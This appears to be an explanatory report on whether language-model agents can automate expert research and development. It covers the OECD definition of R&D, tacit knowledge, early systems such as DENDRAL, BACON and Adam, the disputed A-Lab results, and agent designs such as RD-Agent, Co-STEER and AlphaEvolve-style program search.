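# Whether Language-Model Agents Can Automate Research and Development That Needs Deep Expertise

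## What the question asks and how it can be tested

Research and development (R&D) is the work of finding things out and turning knowledge into new products and methods. A large language model is a computer program that has learned from a huge body of text to predict what comes next, which lets it write prose, answer questions and produce working code. A language-model agent is a system that connects such a model to tools, so that it can run experiments as well as describe them. AI companies want agents to do research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company now has an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction. By March 2028, the company hopes to have an automated researcher, which Fortune (2026) describes as a system that could set its own research questions and run experiments with less human supervision.

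Choosing questions, forming hypotheses, designing methods and judging results separate a researcher from an intern, and they make up most of what people mean by expertise. People disagree about whether agents can do this work as well as someone with years of training, partly because of the evidence and partly because the two sides often have different tasks in mind.

### What counts as research and development

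The standard definition comes from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries that needed a common way to count research spending. The OECD's *Frascati Manual 2015* (2015) defines R&D as "creative and systematic work undertaken in order to increase the stock of knowledge" and to devise new applications of it. An activity has to meet five criteria at once:

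- It is novel. In a company, the finding has to be new to the business and not already in use in its industry, so copying a rival's product does not count.
- It is creative, which means that it rests on original ideas or hypotheses and goes beyond routine changes.
- It is uncertain. At the start nobody can say exactly what the outcome will be, what it will cost, or whether the goal is within reach at all.
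- It is systematic: someone plans it, budgets for it and keeps records.
- It is transferable or reproducible, so that other researchers can use the result and obtain it again. Negative results qualify too.

Similar jobs can fall on opposite sides of this line. A routine autopsy to find the cause of a death is medical care, while a special investigation of deaths to establish the side effects of a cancer treatment is R&D. *Defining Experimental Development* (2019) applies the same criteria to product development, where the R&D stage ends when the work no longer meets all five, however much remains to be done before the product reaches the market. The OECD's *Implications of software development for R&D measurement* (2025), a draft annex to the manual, warns that many software projects do not fully meet the tests of novelty, creativity and uncertainty. A company whose agents write most of its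 code may therefore have automated little R&D as the manual defines it.

R&D is harder to automate than routine work mainly because it is novel and uncertain. A blood test has a known procedure and a known range of results, so a hospital can check a machine that performs it against thousands of past samples. If a research finding is really new, there is no recorded answer to check it against, and a model's training text contains no example of it. Uncertainty also makes failures harder to interpret. A failed routine procedure probably means somebody made a mistake, but when an experiment fails after three weeks, the hypothesis may be false, the apparatus may be badly set up, or success may be one more week away. Someone has to decide which explanation to believe and whether to keep funding the work.

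For *Automation of AI R&D*, Owen (2024) interviewed AI researchers about their own work. The researchers thought engineering would be easier to automate than coming up with ideas, and they named reasoning, novelty and reliability as the obstacles. The interviews predate current agents, so they show only what the researchers expected. Novelty does not make work hard to check in every field. For example, a computer can verify a new mathematical proof if someone writes it in a suitable formal language.

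The useful question is whether an agent's work can meet the Frascati Manual's five criteria for R&D when no person supplies the ideas. The manual also states that "a human input is inherent to creativity in R&D", which would mean that a laboratory with no people could not do R&D, whatever it discovered. That is a poor basis for answering the question, because the manual is a guide for counting staff and money.

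### Agents, harnesses and evaluators

A language model by itself takes in text and returns text. An agent is a language model run in a loop. It receives a goal, proposes an action such as running a program or searching for a paper, gets the result, and proposes the next action based on it, until it finishes or reaches a limit. The program around the model, called the harness or scaffold, runs the model's tool calls, keeps its files, and limits its time and spending. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, points out that testing an agent means testing the harness and the model together. A model may therefore score badly because its harness is clumsy, or score well in one harness and worse in another.

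Microsoft Research's *RD-Agent*, an open-source agent for research on data, follows a loop modeled on how people work. For example, a data analyst might suspect that a certain type of neural network can capture patterns in time-series data. The analyst designs a test on financial data, writes the code, runs it, and uses the model's measured error to improve the next attempt. In RD-Agent, a "research" component proposes ideas and a "development" component implements them.

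Those error figures come from an evaluator, a program that scores a candidate solution automatically. Anthropic uses the broader term "grader", which also includes language models and people who score the work. Evaluators are fast, cheap and consistent. But they can give a low score to a good answer that the programmer did not foresee. Anthropic reports that its model Claude Opus 4.5 failed a flight-booking test because it found a loophole in the booking policy that gave the customer a better result than the expected answer.

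A scorable task is one where an evaluator can measure success. Research is open-ended when nobody has fixed the question, the method or the standard of success in advance. Anthropic advises test builders to choose tasks on which two experts would independently reach the same pass-or-fail verdict. This advice is sensible, but experts often disagree about what a piece of open-ended research is worth, so the tasks that make the best tests tend to be the least like open-ended research.

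### Six phases and three claims

A map of the work helps to show which parts a given result covers. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) offers one for research on AI itself. Epoch AI is a research organisation that studies AI progress, and its model was O\*NET, a database that breaks about 1,000 American jobs into tasks. O\*NET's own entry for computer scientists is too vague to be much help: its first task is to analyse problems and develop solutions "involving computer hardware and software". Epoch AI listed more than sixty narrower tasks and grouped them into six phases. OpenAI, which has used the list to sort its own agents' work, glosses the phases roughly as follows:

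- Decide: what to work on, what to continue, where to put resources
- Design: research ideas and engineering specifications
- Build: code and datasets
- Run: training and testing runs, and the hardware under them
- Analyze: experiments, models and other people's work
- Communicate: findings, feedback, status and decisions

Epoch AI also rated each task from 0, where AI adds nothing, to 5, where AI does it from end to end with little or no human involvement. A 3 means that AI does large parts of the task under close direction and a person still makes the decisions. The ratings are staff judgements, which Epoch AI calls quite subjective. It also concedes that future systems might make progress in ways that look nothing like a human workflow, which a list of human tasks would miss. With that caveat, the map applies reasonably well to other sciences, though in chemistry the Run phase means work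 at a bench, and in any field a phase left to people can delay all the others.

The claim that AI "can do research" may mean that an agent can carry out a task an expert has specified, that it can beat an expert's solution to a fixed problem, or, most ambitiously, that it can choose a worthwhile new project and complete it.

An invented project shows how the phases differ. A team makes software that turns speech into text, and the software works badly for people who stammer. In the Decide phase, the team could spend two months and its computing budget on stammering, noisy rooms or regional accents, and it picks stammering. It has no test to determine the right choice, and it may never learn whether accents would have been a better choice. In Design, a researcher suspects that the model fails because its training recordings are nearly all fluent. She proposes to cut up fluent recordings, repeat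 small pieces to imitate a stammer, train the model on the result and measure its errors on real recordings of people who stammer. In Build, the team writes the code and produces 500 hours of altered speech. In Run, it carries out ten training runs, one of which crashes overnight.

In the Analyze step, the researcher finds that the share of wrong words has fallen from 30% to 22%. She then reads the transcripts and sees that the new model also deletes repetitions that the speaker intended, so that "no, no" comes out as "no". The test recordings contain few such phrases, so the fault barely affects the score. In the Communicate step, she reports both the gain and the fault, and advises against releasing the model until the team has fixed it.

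In a specified task, the agent receives the finished design and instructions to make the dataset, do the ten runs and return a table of error rates. Success covers Build and Run. In a fixed problem, the agent receives the test recordings, a computing budget and the instruction to get the error rate below 22%. It needs its own ideas, so success also covers part of Design, and it can make hundreds of attempts because an evaluator scores each one. But a person has still chosen the problem, and an agent that optimises only the score has no reason to fix the fault with "no, no". In a new project, the agent starts with only the two months and the budget. It has to choose stammering or a better topic, find the fault without a hint that one exists, and drop the idea if the evidence goes against it.

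Proving a more ambitious claim does not necessarily prove the more modest ones. An agent might beat the best human score once in a thousand tries and still fail ordinary assignments too often to be reliable. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) also observe in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* that current benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) mainly cover software engineering and neglect the generation and ranking of research ideas. A rising benchmark score may therefore be good evidence of progress on Build while providing almost no evidence about Decide.

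### What deep expertise consists of

Part of an expert's knowledge is written down in textbooks, papers, manuals and code. Language models have an advantage here, since no person can read as much. Wide reading does not guarantee deep knowledge, however. The RD-Agent paper argues that models lacked specialised knowledge and that an agent had to acquire it through practice in an industry.

Some of what practice teaches is tacit knowledge, which experts use but have not fully written down. The sociologist Harry Collins showed how much it can matter in *The TEA Set* (1974), a study of laboratories building a new kind of gas laser. Nobody he spoke to had succeeded from written sources alone. The successful laboratories had visited or telephoned one with a working laser, or had taken on someone who knew how to build it. Even the people teaching others did not know which details mattered. One laboratory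 passed on equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that the machining had to be very precise. A group that tried to follow the equations could not overcome the difficulties, but an American laboratory got its laser to work using lengths of aluminium banister rail instead.

*Tacit Knowledge, Trust, and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2000) describes a starker case. For about twenty years, physicists in Moscow had reported that sapphire crystals have a quality factor of up to 400 million. The higher the quality factor, the more slowly a vibration in the crystal dies away. Until 1999, no one outside Moscow had measured more than about 50 million. A group in Glasgow got past 100 million only after a week in Moscow and two working visits from a Russian colleague. The Glasgow physicists learned to hang the crystal from fine silk thread instead of piano wire, and to grease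 the thread, which the Russian did by running it along the bridge of his nose. Above all, they learned patience from the visitor, who would keep making tiny adjustments for days, while they had been inclined to accept a figure that came out the same all morning.

Collins lists several reasons why such knowledge stays out of print. Scientists hide it, or journals have no room for it. The scientists sharing a method and those learning it pay attention to different variables. Some things have to be shown, experts do not notice that a habit of theirs matters, and people have some skills, like speaking grammatically, without knowing how they do it. Most of these reasons are temporary, because as a science matures, researchers write down more of its know-how or build it into equipment that anyone can use. So a model that has read everything in print may lack knowledge that an experiment needs,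 but an agent that runs its own experiments could find some of it by trial and error. It would need to know how long to keep trying, which the Glasgow group at first did not.

Research taste is the ability to judge which questions, ideas and results are worth pursuing. Researchers use it to choose projects and to make many smaller decisions, such as which odd result to chase, which experiment would separate two explanations, and when to stop. People acquire it slowly because feedback is slow. A bug in a program shows up in minutes, but it may take a year or more to learn that a project was badly chosen, and a researcher can finish only so many projects in a career. There is also little data for training a model on these judgements, because far fewer finished projects have a clear verdict than coding exercises have an answer. Parts of taste can be tested, however. Chan and colleagues cite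 an early experiment in which AI systems predicted which of two research ideas would score better on benchmarks, in some cases more accurately than human experts. But picking the better of two ideas is easier than coming up with one, and a benchmark score is only a rough guide to an idea's worth.

### Kinds of evidence

Each way of testing agents has its own weakness. Scored tests are prone to contamination, which means that the answers, or close copies of them, were in the model's training data or are available to it online. The agent may then be recalling a solution that it appears to have worked out. New or secret problems reduce this risk, but only until someone publishes them.

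Studies in which experts judge open-ended work do not need an answer key, but expert time is expensive, so the samples stay small. If judges prefer the agent's work in six out of ten comparisons, that is weak evidence that its work is better, because ten coin tosses would give six or more heads about 38% of the time.

Announced discoveries are a biased sample of agents' attempts, since failures rarely make the news. If an agent succeeds in a fraction *p* of independent attempts, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. An agent that succeeds one time in ten therefore has about an 88% chance of at least one success in twenty attempts. That success is still a real discovery, and one may be enough where results are easy to check. But it shows what the agent can do at its best, and readers need the results of all twenty attempts to estimate how often it succeeds.

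Finally, companies and working scientists can report how agents affect real projects, which no outside test reproduces. But they are reporting on themselves, and companies may have a product to sell. The easiest figures to collect, such as how much code a team writes, have an uncertain relation to research progress, as OpenAI acknowledges about its own figures.

| Kind of evidence | Claim it bears on most | Typical weakness |
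|---|---|---|
| Scored tests | Specified task; fixed problem | Contamination; an evaluator that rewards the wrong thing |
| Expert judgement of open-ended work | New project | Small samples; judges who disagree |
| Discoveries in mathematics and the laboratory | Fixed problem; sometimes new project | Selected successes |
| Company measurements and surveys | Specified task, in daily use | Self-report |

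## What machines automated in research before language models

Computers have done parts of scientists' work since the 1960s. Several early systems formed hypotheses, and one tested its own in a laboratory, though none could read a paper. All of them relied on people to prepare the problem first, and the amount of preparation helps show how much of the research the machine did.

### DENDRAL and the chemists' rules

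DENDRAL was a set of programs for working out the structure of molecules. Edward Feigenbaum, a computer scientist, wanted a real scientific problem on which to study how people form hypotheses, and in 1965 the geneticist Joshua Lederberg suggested identifying molecules from mass spectrometer data. A mass spectrometer bombards a substance with electrons, which break its molecules apart, and sorts the charged fragments by mass. The chemist has to infer which molecule would break into those fragments. Knowing how many atoms of each kind the molecule contains is not enough, because the same atoms can bond in many ways.

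*DENDRAL* (Lindsay, Buchanan and colleagues, 1993), a history of the project by its own members, describes a procedure with three stages. A planning program searched the spectrum for telltale features and used them to list pieces that the molecule had to contain or could not contain. A generator then produced every structure that met these constraints, without duplicates. Finally, a testing program predicted how each candidate would break up, compared the prediction with the real spectrum, and ranked the candidates.

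In one small example, a chemist tells the generator that a compound has 12 carbon atoms, 14 hydrogen atoms and one oxygen atom. The chemist adds nine other facts, including that the oxygen is attached to a ring of five carbon atoms and that there are no methyl groups. The generator returns 47 possible structures. The chemist can look through them or do another experiment to shorten the list.

People supplied the rules for reading a spectrum. Lederberg showed an early version to Carl Djerassi, a leading expert on mass spectrometry, who saw "how stupid the program was" but also that it ran. The team asked him what knowledge the program lacked, and a chemist from his laboratory then worked with Buchanan almost daily to turn such knowledge into rules. Nobody had fully written it down before, so the work also helped chemists. It was an early attempt to extract the kind of tacit knowledge that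 Collins found in laser laboratories.

The full program rivalled chemists who were not experts in the field on the families of compounds for which it had rules, but chemists made little use of it. Lindsay and colleagues explain that if the generator produced only a few candidates, the chemist could probably have solved the problem alone, and if it produced a thousand, the problem remained almost unsolved. The program helped most when it left between a dozen and a hundred candidates. They also ran it on the data in about a dozen published papers. It often found other structures that fitted the data, but the chemist's answer was right in all but one case. The chemists may have used knowledge that they left out of their papers.

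### BACON and the laws of physics

BACON was a program that looked for laws in tables of measurements. Pat Langley, Gary Bradshaw and Herbert Simon developed it at Carnegie Mellon University from the late 1970s, partly to test the idea that scientific creativity is ordinary problem solving applied to vaguer problems. *Studying Scientific Discovery by Computer Simulation* (Bradshaw, Langley and Simon, 1983) describes its main rules of thumb. If a quantity stays constant, BACON reports a law. If one quantity consistently rises or falls as another rises, it tries their ratio or product, adds the result to the table as a new quantity, and starts again.

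Kepler's third law, which relates a planet's distance from the Sun (*D*) to the time it takes to complete an orbit (*P*), shows how far these rules can go. The first version of BACON received the distances and periods of three invented planets:

| Planet | *D* | *P* | *D*/*P* | *D*²/*P* | *D*³/*P*² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 4 | 8 | 0.5 | 2 | 1 |
| C | 9 | 27 | 0.33 | 3 | 1 |

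Distance from the sun (*D*) and orbital period (*P*) rise together, so the program tries *D*/*P*. That ratio falls as distance rises, so the program multiplies it by *D* to get *D*²/*P*, which rises. It then multiplies *D*²/*P* by *D*/*P* to get *D*³/*P*², which is the same for every planet, as Kepler's third law states. Langley reports in *Rediscovering Physics with BACON.3* that a later version also found forms of the ideal gas law, Ohm's law, Coulomb's law and Galileo's laws of the pendulum and of constant acceleration.

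BACON could also invent a concept. When people mix two liquids at different temperatures, the final temperature *f* is a weighted average:

*f* = (*c*₁*m*₁*t*₁ + *c*₂*m*₂*t*₂) / (*c*₁*m*₁ + *c*₂*m*₂)

Here *m* is the mass of each liquid, *t* its starting temperature and *c* a constant that depends on the substance. Early investigators who mixed water and mercury could not explain their results without this constant. Around 1760 the Scottish chemist Joseph Black solved the problem by giving each substance a "specific heat", using data that were already 25 to 35 years old. When replacing water with mercury changed the result, BACON likewise assigned a new number to each substance and treated that number as another quantity in the law.

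Critics replied that people had already done the hard part. Chalmers, French and Hofstadter (1992), in *High-level perception, representation, and analogy*, objected that such programs start from representations that people coded by hand, and so skip the work of making sense of a messy situation. Heeffer, in *Models of Scientific Discovery*, checked two of BACON's successes against the history. BACON's developers had admitted contriving the planetary data in the table to fit Kepler's law exactly, although a later version used figures for six real planets and allowed for some error. For the law of refraction, which describes how light bends when it passes from air into water, they gave BACON the sines of the angles, which left only a constant ratio to find.

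Heeffer also examined the refraction table that scholars had relied on for centuries, from Ptolemy's *Optics*. Its figures for air and water fit a different formula perfectly. If *n* is the angle at which the light arrives, in tens of degrees, the angle in the water is (33*n* − *n*²)/4 degrees. For *n* = 1 this gives 8 degrees and for *n* = 8 it gives 50, as in the table. Ptolemy seems to have smoothed his measurements with an arithmetical rule, so a program that fitted a law to the table could have produced the wrong one unless it also checked whether the figures were reliable. Heeffer accepts that BACON can find laws in the data people feed it. Bradshaw and colleagues had said that they were modelling only the step from data to laws, and that collecting data and inventing instruments are also part of discovery.

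### Adam, the robot scientist

Adam did collect its own data. A team led by Ross King at Aberystwyth University in Wales built the system, which studied "orphan" enzymes in baker's yeast. Enzymes are proteins that speed up chemical reactions. An enzyme is an orphan if biologists believe the yeast has it but do not know which gene encodes it. King later returned to yeast with a 2026 system.

*The Automation of Science* (King, Rowland and colleagues, 2009) describes how Adam worked. Adam searched databases of genes and proteins for a gene that might encode the missing enzyme. It took a strain of yeast that lacked this gene and chose chemicals related to the enzyme's reaction. Its robots grew this strain and normal yeast, each with and without the chemicals, and measured growth at least every half hour. If the two responded differently to the chemicals, that supported the hypothesis that the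 gene encoded the enzyme. Adam could design and start more than a thousand such experiments a day.

Adam tested 20 hypotheses about 13 enzymes. Twelve hypotheses with no previous evidence passed the usual statistical threshold, a probability below 5% that chance alone would produce such a result. Six others already had strong support in the scientific literature, which Adam had missed because its database was incomplete. Of the remaining two, one may have been an error and one did not reach the threshold. In 20 tests, chance alone would produce about one result with a probability below 5%, but nine of Adam's results had probabilities below one in 10,000.

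Growth is indirect evidence, so the team purified the proteins from three genes that Adam had linked to one enzyme and tested them directly. All three worked as Adam had predicted, and two had not been known to play that role. The result may have settled a 50-year-old puzzle.

King and colleagues called the knowledge modest but not trivial, and reported that Adam, once set up, needed no human intellectual input to run its cycles of experiments. The setup took a lot of work. The team wrote a logical model of yeast metabolism with about 1,200 genes and 800 chemicals, and software for each stage from hypothesis to statistics. According to the University of Cambridge, biologists there helped build the model, designed the basic format of the experiments, and later worked out why human scientists had missed the genes. Adam could not choose to study anything but yeast growth, and it needed a technician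 nearby in case it broke down.

### Screening drugs, designing chips and tuning models

Companies automated research on a much larger scale, usually one step at a time. In high-throughput screening, robots test large collections of chemicals for an effect on a biological target, such as a protein involved in a disease. The method began at the drug company Pfizer in 1986, at a rate of 800 compounds a week, according to *Origin and evolution of high throughput screening* (2007), a history of its use there. *High-throughput screening of nanoparticles in drug delivery* reports that large companies' collections now hold between half a million and four million compounds. It also reports that 58 drugs approved between 1991 and 2008 had a known starting compound, and that 19 of them came from screening.

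Experts still chose the disease, the target and the test. They also decided how many compounds to screen, how varied the collection should be and how much to spend, which *Team building and leadership in the successful implementation of automation* treats as central questions in a screening programme. After the robots finished, chemists often had to modify a promising compound before it could become a drug.

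Screening got much cheaper, but drugs did not. Scannell and Bosley (2016), in *When Quality Beats Quantity*, report that the cost of testing a collection of compounds fell about tenfold after the mid-1990s, while the R&D cost of each new drug, adjusted for inflation, rose nearly a hundredfold between 1950 and 2010. Their explanation centres on predictive validity, which is how well the ranking of compounds in a test matches their ranking in patients. Suppose that a fraction TPR of the good candidates and a fraction FPR of the bad ones pass a stage. Then

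ratio of good to bad after the stage = ratio before × TPR/FPR

A test that passes half the good compounds and 5% of the bad ones raises the ratio of good to bad tenfold. Using the same test on ten times as many compounds doesn't change the ratio among those that pass.

A larger pool lets the company be choosier, but the benefit is modest and a less accurate test can cancel it. Suppose a company picks the highest scorer among 1,000 compounds, using a test whose scores have a correlation of 0.5 with the effect in patients. If scores and effects both follow a bell curve, its choice will on average be about 1.6 standard deviations better than a typical compound. Screening 100,000 compounds raises this to about 2.2. But if the faster test has a correlation of only 0.37, the figure falls back to 1.6, and the company gains nothing from screening a hundred times as many compounds. Scannell and Bosley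 suspect that the tests in use have become less valid on average, partly because good tests lead to good treatments and companies then move on to diseases that lack good tests. They offer this as a hypothesis, since nobody measures most of the correlations directly. *Impact of high-throughput screening in biomedical research* (2011) rejects the charge that screening caused the decline in productivity and argues that researchers need it to find new types of chemical.

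Engineers drew the layouts of early integrated circuits by hand. Electronic design automation software has since replaced much of this work. An engineer now describes what a circuit should do in a specialised language, and programs choose the logic gates, place them on the chip, route the wires between them and check for errors. The software made it possible to design modern processors, which have billions of transistors that nobody could lay out by hand. Engineers still decide what the chip is for, how to divide it into parts, and how to trade speed against power and cost. They also have to work out why a design misses its targets when the software cannot fix it.

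Automated machine learning applied the same idea to AI research. The user provides a dataset and a measure of success, and software tries different kinds of model and settings to find the combination that scores best. In neural architecture search, a branch of this work, the software also varies how the layers of a neural network connect. In 2016 Barret Zoph and Quoc Le, at Google, had a program try 12,800 network designs on a standard image test, and the best one roughly matched the best human designs of the time. But in 2019 Liam Li and Ameet Talwalkar showed that picking designs at random from a search space that people had defined could compete with much more sophisticated search methods. Much of the expertise was evidently in defining that space. The software also used the data and the measure of success as supplied, so if the data were biased, it optimised a model for the biased data.

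### Learned predictors and self-driving laboratories

A learned predictor replaces a slow measurement with a fast estimate. Finding the three-dimensional shape of one protein could take months or years before AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind system that predicts the shape from the sequence of the protein's building blocks. According to Undark's *What the Rise of AI Scientists May Mean for Human Research*, AlphaFold did this faster than scientists could in the laboratory, and Demis Hassabis and John Jumper won a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for it.

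AlphaFold learned from well over 100,000 protein structures that biologists had measured over about half a century and put in a public database. Biologists had also run a contest since 1994 to predict unpublished structures, which gave the developers a reliable measure of success. AlphaFold solved a problem that experts had considered one of the hardest in biology, and it can predict the shape of a protein that nobody has measured. But it does not choose which proteins to study or what to do with the predicted shapes.

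In a self-driving laboratory, software chooses the experiments and robots run them. In 2020 Andrew Cooper's group at the University of Liverpool reported on a mobile robotic chemist, a wheeled robot with an arm that moved around an ordinary laboratory and used the instruments there. The robot searched for a better photocatalyst (a material that uses light to drive a reaction) for producing hydrogen from water. It ran 688 experiments in eight days. After each batch, a statistical method used the results so far to pick new mixtures that looked promising or informative. The best mixture was six times as active as the starting mixture.

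The chemists had chosen the reaction, the instruments and the ten ingredients whose amounts the robot could vary. The search method used no chemical theory, so the robot found a good recipe, but the search did not show why it worked. Dividing the work this way was still useful, because ten ingredients allow far more combinations than a person could try.

The A-Lab, at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California, had the more ambitious goal of making compounds that calculations had predicted would be stable. Its software planned recipes using published ones, robots mixed and heated the powders, and the software identified the product by X-ray diffraction, which reveals a crystal's structure from how it scatters X-rays. *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023) reported in its original abstract, reproduced on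 the literature site QxMD, that the lab made 41 novel compounds from 58 targets in 17 days.

Other chemists soon disputed this. In a 2024 article in *PRX Energy*, Josh Leeman and colleagues, including Leslie Schoop and Robert Palgrave, reviewed the products and concluded that the A-Lab had discovered no new materials. They found the automated analysis of the X-ray patterns unreliable. The predictions also assumed that each element has its own positions in the crystal, but in real materials two elements often share positions at random. A compound predicted to be new and ordered may actually be a known disordered material, and the two can have very similar X-ray patterns.

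In *Author Correction*, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues acknowledged concerns about the identification and novelty of the compounds. According to a summary of the correction, the team re-examined the patterns by hand and confirmed 36 of 40 reported successes (the original abstract had counted 41). The other four were inconclusive, and the team removed them from the total. They also explained that "novel" had meant new to the prediction platform, not necessarily new to science. The article is now titled *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials*.

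The correction supports the claim that the A-Lab can make many of the compounds on a list with little human help, but not the claim of discovery, because R&D in the OECD's sense has to produce something new to the field. The problem arose in the Analyze phase, where skilled people had to reexamine the data to find out what the robots had made.

### What people fixed in advance

The machines differed greatly, but people always fixed the objective, the range of possible answers, and the apparatus or data.

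| System | Objective | Range of possible answers | Apparatus or data |
|---|---|---|---|
| DENDRAL | Explain a mass spectrum | Structures with a given formula | Spectrometer; chemists' rules |
| BACON | Find a constant relation | Formulas from simple operations | Tables of measurements |
| Adam | Match genes to orphan enzymes | Yeast genes in its databases | Robots that grow yeast |
| Drug screening | Affect a chosen target | The company's compounds | Automated test |
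| Automated machine learning | Raise a score | Listed models and settings | Dataset |
| Mobile robotic chemist | Produce more hydrogen | Mixtures of ten ingredients | Robot and instruments |
| A-Lab | Make target compounds | Recipes for mixing and heating powders | Furnaces; X-ray diffraction |

*Autonomous Agents for Scientific Discovery* (Zhou, Ling and colleagues, 2025) similarly describes early scientific agents as effective on well-defined problems but unable to take part in broader exploration. In terms of the three claims about AI research, the machines carried out specified tasks or solved fixed problems, sometimes better than any person could, but none chose a worthwhile new project. Some newer systems keep the same arrangement. In Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, for example, language models propose programs and an evaluator scores them.

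The pattern reveals little about what later machines can do. The early machines' builders had to fix these things because the software lacked the general knowledge to choose them, which language models have. In *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026) gave groups of agents much less preparation than Adam needed: only a short description of a topic or field and an instruction to make useful progress, with no scientific ideas.

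### Better tools and falling research productivity

If machines have taken over so much work, one might expect each researcher to achieve more. Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb found the opposite in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020). They defined research productivity as

research productivity = growth rate ÷ effective number of researchers

and estimated the effective number by dividing spending on R&D by the wage of a skilled worker. For the American economy as a whole, research productivity halved about every 13 years. In the chip industry, it took more than 18 times as many researchers to double the number of transistors on a chip as in the early 1970s. Chip designers had acquired some of the best automated tools in any industry over the same period.

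These figures don't show whether the tools helped, because they compare researchers now with researchers in the past, who were working on easier problems. If the next doubling has become 90 times as hard and software has made each researcher five times as productive, the industry will need 90/5 = 18 times as many researchers. Without the software it would need 90 times as many, and it might well have stopped trying. But the industry would also need 18 times as many researchers if the problem had become 18 times as hard and the tools had contributed nothing.

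The measure also uses percentage growth, so going from 1,000 transistors to 2,000 counts the same as going from a billion to two billion, although the second step adds a million times as many transistors and needs far finer manufacturing. Measuring how much a tool helps would require comparing researchers with and without it on equally hard problems.

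## How a language-model agent carries out research and development

The older machines searched a range of answers that people had defined, such as mixtures of ten ingredients or formulas built from a few operations. An agent that writes its own programs can search a much wider range, since almost any way of analysing data can be written as a program. The main designs differ in how they choose which programs to write and how they evaluate them.

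### One cycle of RD-Agent

Microsoft's RD-Agent has one component for proposing ideas and another for implementing them. *Towards Persistent Case-Based Memory for Autonomous Data Science* (2026) divides each cycle into five phases. With some invented figures added to the financial example from Microsoft Research, a cycle might go like this:

1. **Hypothesis.** The current model looks at each day's share prices separately and predicts correctly whether a share will rise or fall on 51.0% of days. The research component proposes that a recurrent neural network, which reads a series in order and carries a memory forward, will do better. It specifies the data, the network and the measure of success.
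2. **Code.** The development component writes the program, tries it, reads the error messages and makes repairs until it works.
3. **Run.** The harness runs the program in an isolated environment, where a fault can't damage anything else.
4. **Feedback.** The harness collects the results, and a language model judges them. The network is right on 64% of the days it trained on but only 51.8% of later days, so it has probably memorised a lot of noise.
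5. **Decision.** Since 51.8% beats 51.0%, the new network becomes the one to beat. The research component now proposes a smaller network, which has less room to memorise.

In the last step, the agent revises its hypothesis based on its interpretation of the result. BACON also used each result to choose its next step, but it followed rules its programmers had written in advance.

When the agent repeats the cycle many times, some worthless ideas will look good by luck, so a fair final check needs data that the agent has never used to choose between ideas. The work is also narrow in scope. *QuantEvolve* (2025), which presents a competing system, objects that RD-Agent's version for finance looks only for individual signals that predict returns. A trading strategy also has to combine the signals, decide how much to buy and limit the risk.

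### Co-STEER's store of worked problems

The development component uses a method called Co-STEER. In *Collaborative Evolving Strategy for Automatic Data-Centric Development*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2024) compare it to an engineer's progress from junior to senior. They tested it on financial "factors", formulas that turn market data into a number that may help predict a share's return. The agent receives a list of published factors and has a limited number of attempts to write correct code for them.

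A scheduling agent chooses the order of the tasks. It asks the language model to draw a graph with an arrow from task A to task B if A is simpler and solving it would help with B. The model must also give a reason for each arrow. If attempts at a task keep failing, the scheduler turns to easier tasks first.

An implementation agent writes the code and keeps a store of solved tasks. Each entry includes the failed attempts, the feedback on them and the final solution. When the agent meets an error, it searches the store for similar errors, because a complex new task may not resemble any old one. In one case GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, kept trying to get the date from a table whose rows each had several labels, even though the error message indicated that this was impossible. The store held code from another task that picked out the right label first, and the agent used that example to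 resolve the error. The agent learns only by adding to the store, because the language model doesn't change. Yang, Chen and colleagues start the store with a few solutions by experts.

With GPT-4-turbo, Co-STEER's output had an average correlation of 0.65 with the correct output on 27 factors, where 1 would be perfect. The best of five other methods reached 0.45. The evidence for the scheduler is weaker. Yang, Chen and colleagues added 13 factors whose descriptions were too vague to implement, and compared the scheduler with a random order at four budgets. The scheduler raised the average correlation from 0.21 to 0.28 at the smallest budget and from 0.53 to 0.79 at the largest, but the random order did very slightly better at the second largest. The store also has a practical limit. According to *Towards Persistent Case-Based Memory*, RD-Agent saves its records, but a person has to step in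 before it can reuse them in a different data-science contest.

### What RD2Bench tests

The 27 factors come from RD2Bench, a benchmark introduced in *Towards Data-Centric Automatic R&D* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2024). It was built from financial reports and research papers, and also includes six neural network designs. The model has to find the method in a document, select the right data and write code whose output matches that of a correct version prepared by people. GPT-4-turbo had 20 attempts at each factor. On average, its code ran 80% of the time, produced the right format 38% of the time and had a correlation of 0.57 with the correct output. When only the best attempt at each factor was counted, the correlation was 0.84. But identifying the best attempt requires knowing the correct output, which researchers don't have when the research is new.

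Some mistakes came from missing background knowledge. GPT-4 confused the data column for volume (how many shares changed hands) with the one for volatility (how much the price moved). When Chen and colleagues described the columns more fully, more than 99% of its values were correct. Another formula used an operation that people in finance would recognise from a short description, but GPT-4 wrote an empty function for it and a note asking the user to fill it in.

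RD2Bench tests only whether a model can carry out methods that somebody else invented, which is the Build phase in Epoch AI's terms. Its results for GPT-4 are too old to indicate what current models can do.

### Searching over programs

RD-Agent reasons about one experiment and then the next. A different approach is to generate a large number of programs and let an evaluator sort them:

```
store = [starting program and its score]
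repeat until the budget runs out:
    parent   = a program from the store, usually a good one
    examples = a few other programs from the store
    change   = the model's proposal for improving the parent,
               given the examples and all their scores
    child    = the parent with the change made
    score    = evaluator(child)
    add child and score to the store
return the program with the best score
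```

The approach is older than language models. In genetic programming, software makes random changes to programs and keeps the versions that score well, but most random changes break the program. A language model was trained on a great deal of code and many papers, so a larger share of its changes make sense. The evaluator rejects those that don't work, so the loop can run for thousands of steps without building on the model's mistakes.

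If the loop always chose the best program so far as the parent, it would soon be refining one idea and would miss better ones that need several changes before they show an improvement. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that deliberately keeps a varied store of programs, partly by dividing them into separate populations. The system, built at Google DeepMind, also saves computing time by testing each new program on easy cases first and dropping it if it does badly. It used two Gemini models, a fast one to produce many proposals and a stronger one for occasional better ones.

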